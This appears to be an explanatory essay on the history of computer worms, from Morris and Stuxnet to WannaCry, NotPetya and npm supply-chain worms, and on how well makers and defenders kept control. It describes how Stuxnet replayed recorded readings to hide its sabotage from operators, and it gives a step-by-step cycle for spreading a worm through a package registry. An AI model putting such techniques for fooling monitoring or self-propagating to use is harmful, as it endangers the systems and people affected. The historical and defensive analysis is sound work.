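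Spafford says that a second incident prompted this step. On 29 November an intruder broke into a machine on the military network, officials cut the network's links again, and two days of rumours followed. But the Department of Defense's summary, which several officials had cleared by telephone on 18 November, already mentions a prototype centre at Carnegie Mellon. The worm probably started the plan, and the break-in sped it up. CERT at first covered only the military network and its civilian counterpart, so much of the internet still had nobody to call.

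### Who lost control?

By Chin and colleagues' definition, Morris controlled only the worm's wide spread, since he wanted it to spread widely, and it did. He failed to limit it to one copy per machine or keep it from disturbing anyone. He also failed to stay anonymous, since the *New York Times* named him that Saturday. He lacked a working control loop from the moment he released the worm. He could see roughly what was happening and knew what ought to change, but his only means of changing it was a message to strangers, which depended on the network his worm was disrupting.

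The network's users also lost control, though for a shorter time. They could always shut down or disconnect their computers, and many did, but they wanted computers that worked and stayed connected. They got that back in about two days, using improvised methods that benefited from Morris's own mistakes. Stopping a worm this way is weaker evidence of control than having a packet ready to stop it, as Shoch and Hupp did for the Xerox worm.

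An owner lost some control as soon as a stranger's program was running on the machine, whether or not it caused trouble. Morris lost control only when his check failed to limit the number of copies, which is why users found the worm within hours. If the check had worked, each computer would have carried a single copy, as he intended, and its owner might not have known. According to experts GAO consulted, a slightly improved version could have altered files undetected for weeks.

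## Did Stuxnet escape its makers?

Nineteen years after the Morris worm, somebody released Stuxnet, a worm that altered its victims' work undetected for years. Its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran. The plant had thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Pipes linked the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial computers made by Siemens, called programmable logic controllers (PLCs), ran the centrifuges, and engineers programmed the PLCs from Windows computers with a Siemens package called Step 7. None of this equipment was connected to the internet.

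The United States and Israel built the worm together, according to anonymous officials who spoke to Sanger (2012) for the *New York Times* article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. The article reports that President George W. Bush authorised the project and President Barack Obama continued it. The developers tested the worm on centrifuges, including some from Libya's abandoned weapons programme, that had the same design as Iran's. One participant said the original aim was to "throw a little sand in the gears". Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, similarly told Congress in *Fully Operational* (2025) that the makers wanted small, repeated damage that would be hard to detect, to buy time for diplomacy.

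### Sabotage behind normal readings

Engineers at the security company Symantec spent months working out what the worm did, and they later found an older version, which they numbered 0.5. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, describe how it attacked the valves that let gas in and out of the centrifuges:

1. It waited, typically for about 30 days, until the plant had been running steadily.
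2. It recorded the readings that the PLC was receiving from the equipment.
3. It closed the valves on most of the centrifuges in six cascades, and replayed the recorded readings so that nothing seemed to have changed.
4. It waited up to about two hours for the pressure to rise, opened most of the other valves for a few minutes, and then went back to the first step.

That part of the plant had 18 cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that attacking only a third of them could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

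The later versions, numbered from 1.001, changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. After about 13 days of normal running, the code raised the frequency driving the motors from the usual 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes. Roughly 27 days later, it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes and then restored it. Zetter explains that the high speed strained the rotors, while the low speed let the separated isotopes mix again, undoing the enrichment. She says these versions also sent recorded readings to the control room.

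Engineers who suspected the PLC's program couldn't easily check or replace it. If they opened the program on an infected computer, the worm hid its own code, and if they loaded a clean program, it put the code back. According to Zetter, the valve attack also disabled the safety system that should have shut the centrifuges down.

Stuxnet's attack depended on recognising the right plant. The 1.x versions attacked a PLC only if it was a particular Siemens model with a particular communications card. The PLC also had to be connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set motor speeds, from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The code then checked that the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Version 0.5 was even more selective. It read the labels that engineers had given their valves and sensors, and looked for sections named A21 to A28, a naming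 scheme that matches Natanz.

Zetter reports that Stuxnet reached computers all over the world but ran its payload only at Natanz, so its built-in checks worked. Its makers had to set these limits in advance because they couldn't send commands to a plant that was cut off from the internet.

### How many centrifuges broke?

International inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz, but they couldn't tell from the counts why machines had been removed. The largest loss came in the winter of 2009–10. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, and that Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of service by February. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that these had broken. Centrifuges of this type often broke, but rarely so many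 in so short a time, and Stuxnet was a possible cause.

Two months later the same three researchers were more confident, calling the effect "significant" in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). By then Iran had partly confirmed the attack. Its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, had acknowledged that a Western virus reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. That suggests the virus arrived in mid-2009, when the first speed-changing version appeared.

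Another figure close to 1,000 is the drop in the number of centrifuges actually enriching uranium. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from Zetter's book, puts this drop at 984 between June and November 2009. That equals six cascades of 164, so the operators were probably switching off whole cascades, including machines that still worked. Sanger's officials say the operators did this whenever a few centrifuges failed. Zetter leaves open whether the new version of Stuxnet caused the drop or the old one was still affecting the plant.

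Officials told Sanger that a new version of the worm brought down just under 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, within a week of a White House meeting about the worm's discovery. The inspectors' counts show a loss of that size about half a year earlier. Unless Iran had two such losses, the officials misremembered the date. The counts are better evidence because the inspectors made them at the time.

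People disagree even more about what the damage achieved. The Obama administration estimated internally that the attacks had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but sceptics inside and outside the government pointed out that enrichment had recovered. Iran Times quotes a report by Albright's institute which found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the growth of its stockpile. The same report noted that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, so the 1,000 lost to Stuxnet were a substantial part of what remained. Yet the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) also found that, after the attack, the plant for a time got more product from the gas it fed in.

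Stuxnet's makers probably got the disruption they wanted, but the estimate of a two-year delay is less reliable. It comes from the government that ran the operation, and it depends on what Iran would have built otherwise. In GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger himself says nobody will ever know that.

### Reach and containment

Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (May 2026), says that a Dutch mole installed the first version of the worm at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. That version could copy itself only through Step 7 project files, which engineers share when they work on a PLC, so it tended to stay among people with the right sort of equipment. Somebody submitted a copy to a public virus-scanning service that November, but nobody recognised it for about five years.

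McDonald and colleagues take the later change of tactics as a sign that version 0.5 did not achieve everything its makers hoped. The versions that followed spread far more aggressively.

| Version | Earliest date | How it spread | What it attacked | Stop date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | Step 7 project files only | Valves | 4 July 2009 |
| 1.001 | Built 22 June 2009 | Project files, USB drives, several routes across local networks | Speed | 24 June 2012 |
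| 1.100 and 1.101 | Built 1 March and 14 April 2010 | As 1.001, but merely viewing an infected USB drive's contents was enough | Speed | 24 June 2012 |

According to Zetter's book, the makers now infected outside companies that probably did work for the plant, expecting that an employee would eventually carry the worm in on a USB drive. They also limited its spread. The worm deleted itself from a USB drive after infecting three computers from it. An infected computer stopped infecting new drives after 21 days, and from 24 June 2012 the worm would no longer install itself on any computer.

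These limits were looser than they sound. The rule of three applied to each drive, and nothing limited the number of drives. If each infected computer passes the worm to one drive, and that drive infects three more computers, the number of new infections triples every round and reaches about 59,000 in the tenth. Morris's one-in-seven rule had a similar flaw. Stuxnet could also spread across a local network without a drive. The expiry date could not stop a fast outbreak, because it was more than two years away when the most contagious version appeared.

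Tighter limits on Stuxnet's spread might have defeated its purpose. The makers could not know which contractor, drive or laptop would eventually carry it into the plant. Each extra route improved its chances of getting there but also infected more outsiders' computers. A worm that stopped after three computers in total would have been easy to contain, but it probably would never have reached the plant.

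iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* judges that the 2009 version was not "viral enough" to meet all its makers' goals, and that the more contagious one gave them away. Zetter told Congress that they "got reckless". Symantec's engineers were more forgiving. They thought that self-copying might have been necessary to find the right computer, and that the makers might have accepted the infections elsewhere as the price.

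By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60,000 of them in Iran, with infected addresses in more than 155 countries. It counted only machines that could contact the makers' servers over the internet, and Iran appears to have blocked those connections in August, so the true number was higher. Kaspersky, another security company, later wrote of hundreds of thousands, and Zetter told Congress it was millions, but said nobody knows the exact number. Of these figures, only Symantec's is based on a published count.

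### Did it get out of Natanz?

The best-known explanation for the outbreak comes from officials who spoke to Sanger. They told him that in the summer of 2010 an error in the code let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and went online, they said, the worm failed to detect that it was somewhere new and copied itself around the world. Sanger says in the GBH interview that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they originally supposed that somebody had released the worm outside the plant in the hope that it would get in.

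Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the computer's name, its network and the time to a list inside the new copy. Anyone who recovers a copy can therefore trace its chain of infections back to the first machine. Symantec's engineers collected 3,280 copies, which together recorded about 12,000 infections. Every chain led back to one of ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Grooten (2014) reports in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* that Symantec's Liam O'Murchu concluded that all the infections had originated outside the Natanz plant.

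Symantec withheld the organisations' names, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) worked out most of them from the network names in the lists. At least four of the five supplied or installed industrial control systems. The major outbreak began at one of these, an engineering company in Isfahan called Behpajooh, on 23 March 2010. A month later the worm spread from there to a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, the country's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh had many computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. By July this branch of the outbreak had reached Russia and Belarus.

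The evidence is incomplete, because the 12,000 recorded infections are about an eighth of those Symantec counted, and its engineers warned that they had recovered few of the copies in existence. A few copies might have left Natanz on a laptop and never been collected. But the March 2010 version accounts for 69 percent of the recorded infections, and the main chain of infections runs from a contractor to a steelworks months before the escape that the officials described. Stuxnet may also have leaked from Natanz, but the outbreak can be explained without such a leak.

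The claim that Stuxnet spread because of a programming error also doesn't fit the code well. The worm checked its surroundings before it sabotaged anything, but it was designed to infect ordinary Windows computers wherever it found them, including an engineer's laptop outside Natanz, because it had to travel through ordinary offices to reach the plant. It spread so widely because someone had given it more ways to spread. Kaspersky still attributes the outbreak to "errors or design flaws", but *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Symantec, 2010) describes the code as "mostly bug-free".

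Part of the officials' story may be true. One of the people briefing Obama blamed a modification by the Israelis and did not know whether Americans had taken part. Somebody did modify the worm in early 2010, adding the more contagious USB method, and the result may well have surprised officials in Washington. If so, they correctly blamed a change to the code, though they were mistaken about where the trouble started. They briefed Obama within days of the discovery, long before anyone outside had published an analysis of the lists.

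### What the makers controlled

Stuxnet's makers kept control of the payload even on machines they had never meant to infect. Many of those machines needed cleaning, and some crashed, but the centrifuge code stayed inactive on them. The makers met Chin and colleagues' definition of control because they set a goal, damage at Natanz and nowhere else, and reliably achieved it.

The makers did much worse at controlling the spread, though they had better tools than Morris. Copies on connected computers contacted two servers, through which the makers could send them new code to run. Copies on the same local network passed updates to one another, and the worm contained a routine for uninstalling itself. The makers could therefore probably have uninstalled many of the copies during the nearly four months after the Behpajooh infection. Symantec's engineers began monitoring the traffic on 20 July and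 detected nobody sending new code. Uninstalling the worm might also have removed copies on their way to Natanz, which would have been a reason not to do it.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on what the makers wanted. Officials who spoke to Sanger said the worm was never supposed to leave the plant's machines. That can't be literally true, because it started at contractors. But people who didn't care how far it went would hardly have written the rule of three to limit its spread. They wanted a limited spread and failed to get it, as did the makers of NotPetya, another state's weapon, seven years later.

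That failure ended their secrecy. They had nearly lost it in July 2009, when an engineer at Neda, one of the infected contractors, complained on a Siemens forum about a fault that seemed to travel on USB drives. He suspected a virus but found nothing when he scanned for one. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found the worm while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. Within about seven weeks Microsoft had patched the flaw that let the worm spread from USB drives.

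Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down, and decided to continue. He could still stop the next attack, but he had little control over the copies that had already spread. The worm's expiry date eventually stopped new infections, at least on computers whose clocks were set correctly, though Synopsys' *Whatever happened to Stuxnet?* notes that Microsoft was still detecting the worm in late 2015.

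Stuxnet may not be typical of such weapons, since people know about it only because it spread too far. The same 2026 article by Zetter describes Fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that also copied itself across its victims' networks. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne deciphered it with the help of AI, and researchers at Symantec then confirmed that it was meant to alter the results of simulated nuclear explosions so that engineers would think their designs had failed. The United States, Israel or an ally probably built it, and the target was probably Iran, but nobody knows whether the victims ever found it.

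### What the operators lost

The operators at Natanz lost more control than anyone else. They could halt the centrifuges and often did, so by the off-switch test they were in charge throughout. But the sensing step of their control loop had failed, because the readings they saw had been recorded on a different day. They could see that centrifuges were failing but could not find out why. Replacing a centrifuge or reloading the PLC from an infected computer did not remove the worm.

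The Iranians eventually worked out that they could not trust their instruments. Sanger reports that international inspectors heard that Iranians had been posted inside the plant to watch the machines and radio back what they saw. This was a sensible way to restore a reliable check on the machines, since the worm could falsify a reading but not what a person saw in the hall. Officials told Sanger that managers also fired staff over the failures. Zetter says that even after the worm was discovered, engineers in the nuclear programme had less confidence in their computers and equipment.

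## What stopped the worms that did the most damage?

Stuxnet did little harm to most people whose computers it infected, because its payload did nothing outside Natanz. Other worms have disrupted hospitals, navies and shipping companies, and the people who stopped them were rarely the ones who had released them. In August 2003, somebody tried to stop one worm by releasing another.

### A worm to cure a worm

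Blaster appeared on 11 August and got into Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed a week later through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, it was also programmed to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

Welchia found machines to repair by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is present at an address. A presentation to NANOG, a group of network operators, explains that Welchia concentrated on addresses near its host's own, in blocks of about 65,000. If 1,000 infected machines in one organisation each work through a block, they send 65 million pings, many of them across the organisation's own network. Large organisations therefore suffered badly, while researchers monitoring the wider internet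 would have seen few infections. The patch added to the load, and Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reports that when too many PCs on a network downloaded it at once, the traffic brought the network down.

Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps PCs came almost to a standstill. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it. Smarter MSP says that Blaster had never infected the Navy's computers, so all the harm there came from Welchia, the worm meant to remove it. Theresa Rowe (2003) of Oakland University told colleagues elsewhere that a flood of pings had effectively stopped all the university's traffic, adding to the effects of a power cut. In Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Symantec complained that Welchia was keeping administrators from cleaning up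 after Blaster.

Nicholas Weaver (2003), one of the three researchers who had modelled Code Red's growth, wrote to a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. One badly designed worm isn't enough to prove that, since Welchia's author could have made it search more slowly. But a slower worm is also less likely to catch up with the infection. Cohen had warned that a cure for a running system probably has to spread faster than the infection, and Welchia started a week behind.

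Welchia also acted without consent. It restarted strangers' computers and installed software that their owners might still have been testing, whereas Shoch and Hupp's colleagues had agreed to lend their machines to the Xerox worms. In August, Welchia's deletion date was still more than four months away, so each organisation had to remove the worm on its own.

### Cutting Conficker off from its operators

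Conficker began to spread in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, attributes it to a Ukrainian criminal group. Infected machines looked for instructions at a changing list of domains (names such as example.com), which the worm calculated from the date. The operators needed to register only one of these domains to send commands.

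Anyone who had decoded the worm could calculate the same list of domains in advance. Security companies and the organisations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group, which blocked the domains before the operators could use them.

Conficker's operators fought back with a new version in early 2009. The *Conficker Summary and Review* by ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, describes how this version used domains more aggressively and let infected machines pass code directly to one another. SecurityWeek reports that its domains came from 103 national registries, most of which had no formal relationship with ICANN. Local laws sometimes made blocking the domains difficult.

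The US Department of Homeland Security funded a review of the results, the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that nearly everyone the reviewers interviewed thought the working group had kept the worm's authors from commanding the infected machines. That verdict is a little generous, because ICANN's chronology shows that another version became active on already infected machines on 1 April 2009. Somebody could therefore still get new code to some of them, probably through the direct connections.

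Another reason Conficker never carried out a major attack, according to Halstead and Righetti, is that its makers feared prosecution. If so, the working group deserves less of the credit. But the makers must have been hard to find, since iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists the failure to identify them among the effort's main shortcomings.

The group considered its inability to clean the infected computers its biggest failure. It could block a domain by agreement with a registry, but cleaning a computer usually requires the owner's help, and owners have little reason to look for a worm that receives no orders. Conficker could also spread without its operators. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports that it continued to infect computers after researchers had taken over its command system.

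By 2015, the operators of the Conficker worm had lost most of their control over the computers it had infected, but many owners had not regained control either. Researchers in the Netherlands were still seeing infected machines contact their sinkhole, a server that receives traffic meant for a worm's operators, from more than a million internet addresses. The number of machines could be higher or lower, because an office may share one address and a home computer may use several in turn. It is unclear whether national clean-up campaigns helped. Finland made a special effort and kept Conficker in check, but Norway and Sweden did so without a campaign.

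### How one web address stopped WannaCry

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Halstead and Righetti report that NSA analysts took nearly a year to develop the tool and that the agency kept it secret for at least five years. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March, a month before the leak.

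On Friday 12 May somebody used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a form of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Halstead and Righetti treat it as North Korean. On each new computer it worked as follows:

1. The worm copied a file onto the computer and ran it.
2. The file tried to connect to a single web address, a long string of apparently random letters.
3. If it got a response, it stopped there.
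4. If it got none, it began attacking other computers, encrypted the victim's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin.

Nobody owned the address, so at first the file always reached the last step. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic who wrote under the name MalwareTech, noticed the address in the code. He was supposed to be on holiday that week, he wrote in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). According to Domain Incite, he registered the address for about ten dollars because he assumed the worm's authors might use it to send commands. New copies of the worm now got a response and stopped. By then the outbreak had lasted about seven hours and reached some 230,000 computers.

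Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) insists that registering the domain was no accident, since collecting such domains was Hutchins's job, but acknowledges that the company did not initially know it was a kill switch. The worm's authors may not have thought of it as one either. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie considers it possible that they wanted a way to stop the worm, but thinks it more likely that they were trying to detect sandboxes, isolated systems in which researchers run suspicious programs. Some sandboxes fake a response to every web request, so a response from an address nobody owned would reveal one, and the worm could quit before showing what it did. Once Hutchins registered the address, every computer that could reach it looked like a sandbox to the worm. The sandbox explanation is more convincing, because an author who wanted a private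 stop signal would probably not have left the address for anyone to buy.

The kill switch worked only while the address responded. Attackers repeatedly flooded it with traffic, and Kryptos Logic's staff worked through the night to keep it online. The company also suspects that some internet providers and firewall operators blocked the address because it appeared in malicious code, which would have removed their own users' protection.

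Hutchins was too late to protect much of England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry had affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 escaped infection but reported disruption, some because they had shut down email and other systems before receiving central advice. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at more than 19,000. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients, and two were still doing so four days later.

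Some trusts had cut off their own communications, much as administrators did during the Morris worm, and staff resorted to WhatsApp on their personal phones. Computers at another 21 trusts contacted the web address but did not lock anyone out, so the kill switch probably spared some of those trusts.

The NHS could have prevented all of this. Its digital agency had told organisations in March and April to install the patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, the agency had inspected security at 88 trusts and all had failed, but it had no power to make them improve. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. When Kryptos Logic tested the worm on the older Windows XP, which got much of the blame at the time, the machines tended to crash instead of becoming infected.

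WannaCry continued to circulate. Sophos's software recorded 5.1 million attempted infections in the last three months of 2018, but the original file accounted for only 40 of them. Mackenzie examined 2,725 altered versions that together made up nearly 98 percent of the attempts. Somebody had disabled the kill switch in all of them, but their copies of the encryption program were corrupt, so they spread without encrypting anything.

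The most common altered version first appeared on 14 May 2017, so somebody took at most two days to bypass the kill switch. The damaged file prevented a second disaster and even gave some protection, because the original WannaCry does not infect a computer that already has a copy. These broken worms did by accident roughly what Welchia's author had tried to do deliberately, though the machines they infected remained open to other attacks.

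### NotPetya runs out of computers

Nobody found a comparable switch for NotPetya, which struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It demanded a ransom of $300, but its real purpose was to destroy data. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* describes how it first entered systems through MeDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Fortune (2018) reports that the British and American governments blamed Russia in February 2018.

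NotPetya used EternalBlue, but patching gave less protection than it had against WannaCry. Columbia SIPA (2022) explains that the attackers added Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords from a computer's memory. If an administrator had logged in to one unpatched computer, NotPetya could steal the password and use it to enter patched ones.

Its makers did limit its reach. Halstead and Righetti note that it spread within networks but, unlike WannaCry, did not use EternalBlue to jump from one network to another. It probably stopped mainly because it had infected most of what it could reach. People who tried to intervene were usually too late. Ukraine's postal service tried to shut down its computers when it discovered the attack, but the worm still infected 70 percent of them.

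But a company's network can cross many borders. The shipping company Maersk had MeDoc on one computer in its Ukrainian operation. NotPetya spread from there and nearly wiped all of the company's data. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk lost up to $300 million. NotPetya reached more than 60 countries, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative cites reports that it did damage in Russia too. If its makers wanted to hurt only Ukraine, they failed to keep the damage there.

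Stopping the worm did not undo all the damage. A Ukrainian official said the attack had disabled about a tenth of the country's computers and that roughly half of these were beyond repair.

### The $10 billion estimate

The usual figure for NotPetya's worldwide cost, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, and no public calculation supports it.

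Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) made a more careful estimate in *Pirates without Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They added up the losses reported by eight large victims outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the profits of those firms' customers with the profits of similar companies that had not bought from a victim. The customers had lost a further $7.3 billion, for a total of $9.1 billion.

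This method can overstate the loss to society. A shop that can't get stock from a victim might lose $1 million in profit to a rival. Together the two have lost nothing, but if the rival is in the comparison group, the gap between them has grown by $2 million. Some of the victims' reported losses were also just delayed sales. On the other hand, the study leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred.

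Halstead and Righetti estimate $17 billion after making a rough allowance for Ukraine. They get only $2.6 billion worldwide when they start from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP. So $10 billion is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate, but the true figure could easily be a few times smaller. Dollar figures also understate the harm to Ukrainians, whose incomes were 10 to 20 times lower than those in other affected countries.

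The cost of WannaCry is even less certain. Halstead and Righetti put it between $1 billion and $4 billion. Columbia SIPA repeats the widely quoted $4 billion, which came from an insurance firm. Halstead and Righetti could not find the firm's calculation.

### Could either worm have cost $100 billion?

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes could have made both worms far more destructive. WannaCry's creators could have left out the kill switch, and NotPetya's creators could have let it spread between networks. Either worm would also have spread further if it had exploited a flaw that had no patch. Halstead and Righetti use four methods to estimate the damage that a worst-case version released in 2017 would have caused.

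| Basis of the estimate | Main assumption | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's growth | Infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| Ukraine's economic loss | The whole world loses 0.5 percent of GDP | $408 billion |
| Ukraine's ruined computers | Owners replace 5 percent of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's | Ransomware spreads by email to between 30 million and 73 million computers | $85 billion to $193 billion |

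The third result contains an arithmetic error, since 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti reject the highest figures because they expect that defenders would react, infections would slow as vulnerable machines ran out, and a company already at a standstill would lose little more if the rest of its computers failed. They settle on damage on the order of $100 billion, an estimate that relies heavily on the Lloyd's scenarios.

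They are clearly right that the kill switch was easy to remove, since somebody removed it within two days. It is harder to estimate how many more computers WannaCry would have infected without the kill switch. Their growth table assumes that 230,000 infections caused $2 billion of damage, or about $8,700 per computer. At that rate, $100 billion of damage would require 11.5 million infections. At Lloyd's lower cost of about $2,700 per computer, it would require 37 million.

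WannaCry was spreading fast enough to reach such numbers. Suppose 40 million computers were vulnerable, a tenth of those running the older versions of Windows that it could attack. With a doubling time of 1.2 hours, infections would have risen from 230,000 to 11.5 million in a little over seven hours, and to 37 million in about thirteen, according to the growth equation used for Code Red. Few people could have organised a defence in that time, especially on a Friday night.

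But nobody knows whether 40 million computers were both unpatched and reachable. Halstead and Righetti infer from Kryptos Logic's data that infections could have been 50 to 200 times higher. The company said that the kill switch had averted 14 to 16 million infections, but that number includes repeat infections of the same computer. It put the number of separate computers at 2 to 3 million, about ten times the number infected before the switch. At the two costs per computer above, that would mean $5 billion to $26 billion of damage. This range is the closest thing to a measurement, but it is probably too low because the kill switch also kept newly infected computers from infecting others.

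The other two changes differ greatly in difficulty. Letting NotPetya jump between networks would have been simple, since WannaCry already did so, and NotPetya could then have used stolen passwords to reach patched computers inside each network it entered. Finding another exploit like EternalBlue would have been much harder, and Halstead and Righetti call this the main bottleneck for anyone building such a worm. Still, it was partly luck that a patch existed in 2017. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue two months earlier, WannaCry's creators would have had a free exploit for which there was no patch.

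The estimates based on Ukraine are the weakest. They assume that NotPetya would have hit every country as hard as it hit Ukraine, which its makers had targeted through a local accounting program. The head of Ukraine's cyber police also called such damage figures rather arbitrary.

A quick reaction by defenders might not have reduced the cost as much as Halstead and Righetti expect. More than half of the NHS trusts that WannaCry disrupted were not infected, and some of these were disrupted because they had switched off their own systems. A larger outbreak would have led many more organisations to do the same. Damage of $100 billion is therefore plausible for a worm with no kill switch and no patch. For WannaCry without its kill switch but with the patch available, the evidence better supports a figure in the tens of billions.

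## Are worms better contained now than they were?

Defenders did far better after 2004 against worms like Slammer and Blaster. Halstead and Righetti adapted the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major cyberattacks from 1998 to 2023, which includes 17 worms. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, and lone hackers probably wrote at least eight of those. Criminal groups released the next two, Storm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. States released the last two, WannaCry and NotPetya, nine years later.

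The list is a rough guide. A worm qualifies only if some public source claimed it did more than $800 million in damage, and Halstead and Righetti think many such claims were far too high, including $65 billion for an email worm called SoBig. Blaster and Welchia are missing. Halstead and Righetti still believe the trend, because they know of no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time. But consultants and journalists may have lost interest in such figures after 2005, which would have made later worms less likely to qualify.

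Infection counts are better evidence. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers in 2000, and Conficker infected about 10 million from 2008, while WannaCry and NotPetya together infected fewer than a million. Worms also became harder to write. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate by Calleja and colleagues that ILOVEYOU took one person two weeks. They think WannaCry and NotPetya needed at least a year of work by hackers as skilled as a state's.

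### Why the old worms died out

Most of the early worms spread by email. Microsoft introduced a new email filter in 2003, and by 2004 it was catching more than 90 percent of spam.

To break in directly, a worm needed a computer that was both unpatched and reachable. Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003. In 2004 it turned on automatic updates by default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 to 90 percent. That year it also turned on the Windows firewall by default, which discards unsolicited incoming connections. Later versions of Windows made exploits harder to write, for example by preventing code from running in parts of memory meant for data.

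In the growth equation for Code Red, the rate *K* is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so each patched machine also slows the worm's spread to unpatched ones. If owners had patched 90 percent of the worm's 360,000 targets beforehand, leaving 36,000, *K* would have been 0.18 per hour instead of 1.8. Code Red would then have needed about 58 hours instead of 7 to infect half of the vulnerable machines, more than twice the 24 hours that CAIDA allowed for a human response.

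Attackers also had their own reasons to stop using worms. According to Halstead and Righetti, a criminal whose worm infects computers worldwide attracts more police attention than one who picks his victims. Worms can also make little money. WannaCry's Bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000, while North Korea stole up to $1.5 billion in one targeted attack on a cryptocurrency exchange. Some of the decline therefore reflects attackers' choices, and it could reverse even if defences stay as strong as they are.

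### How a worm spreads through a package registry

The worms that began to appear in September 2025 did not need an exploit like Slammer's. They spread through package registries, public stores from which programmers' tools automatically download shared code. The best known are npm, for the JavaScript language, and PyPI, for Python. One program may use hundreds of packages, most of them maintained by strangers. The cycle usually goes like this:

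1. An attacker takes over the account of somebody who maintains a popular package and publishes a poisoned version of it.
2. Another programmer's computer, or a company's build server (a machine that assembles and tests software), downloads that version. A script inside it runs during installation.
3. The script searches the machine for credentials, including the tokens, or passwords for programs, that let the owner publish on npm.
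4. The script uses a stolen token to find every package its owner can publish. It adds itself to each one, raises the version number and publishes the result.
5. Other people install those packages, and the cycle repeats.

The installation finishes normally and the package still works, so most programmers notice nothing. A firewall that blocks unrequested connections doesn't help, because the programmer requested the download. Automatic updating, which helped to eliminate the old worms, helps these ones spread. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that build servers often fetch the newest version of a package as soon as it appears.

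### From Shai-Hulud to Tensorlake

The first of these worms was Shai-Hulud. According to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, it affected more than 700 packages in September 2025, and a second wave that November infected about 800. The worm posted stolen credentials in public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. The security company Aikido estimated that 26,300 repositories held data stolen in the second wave, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*.

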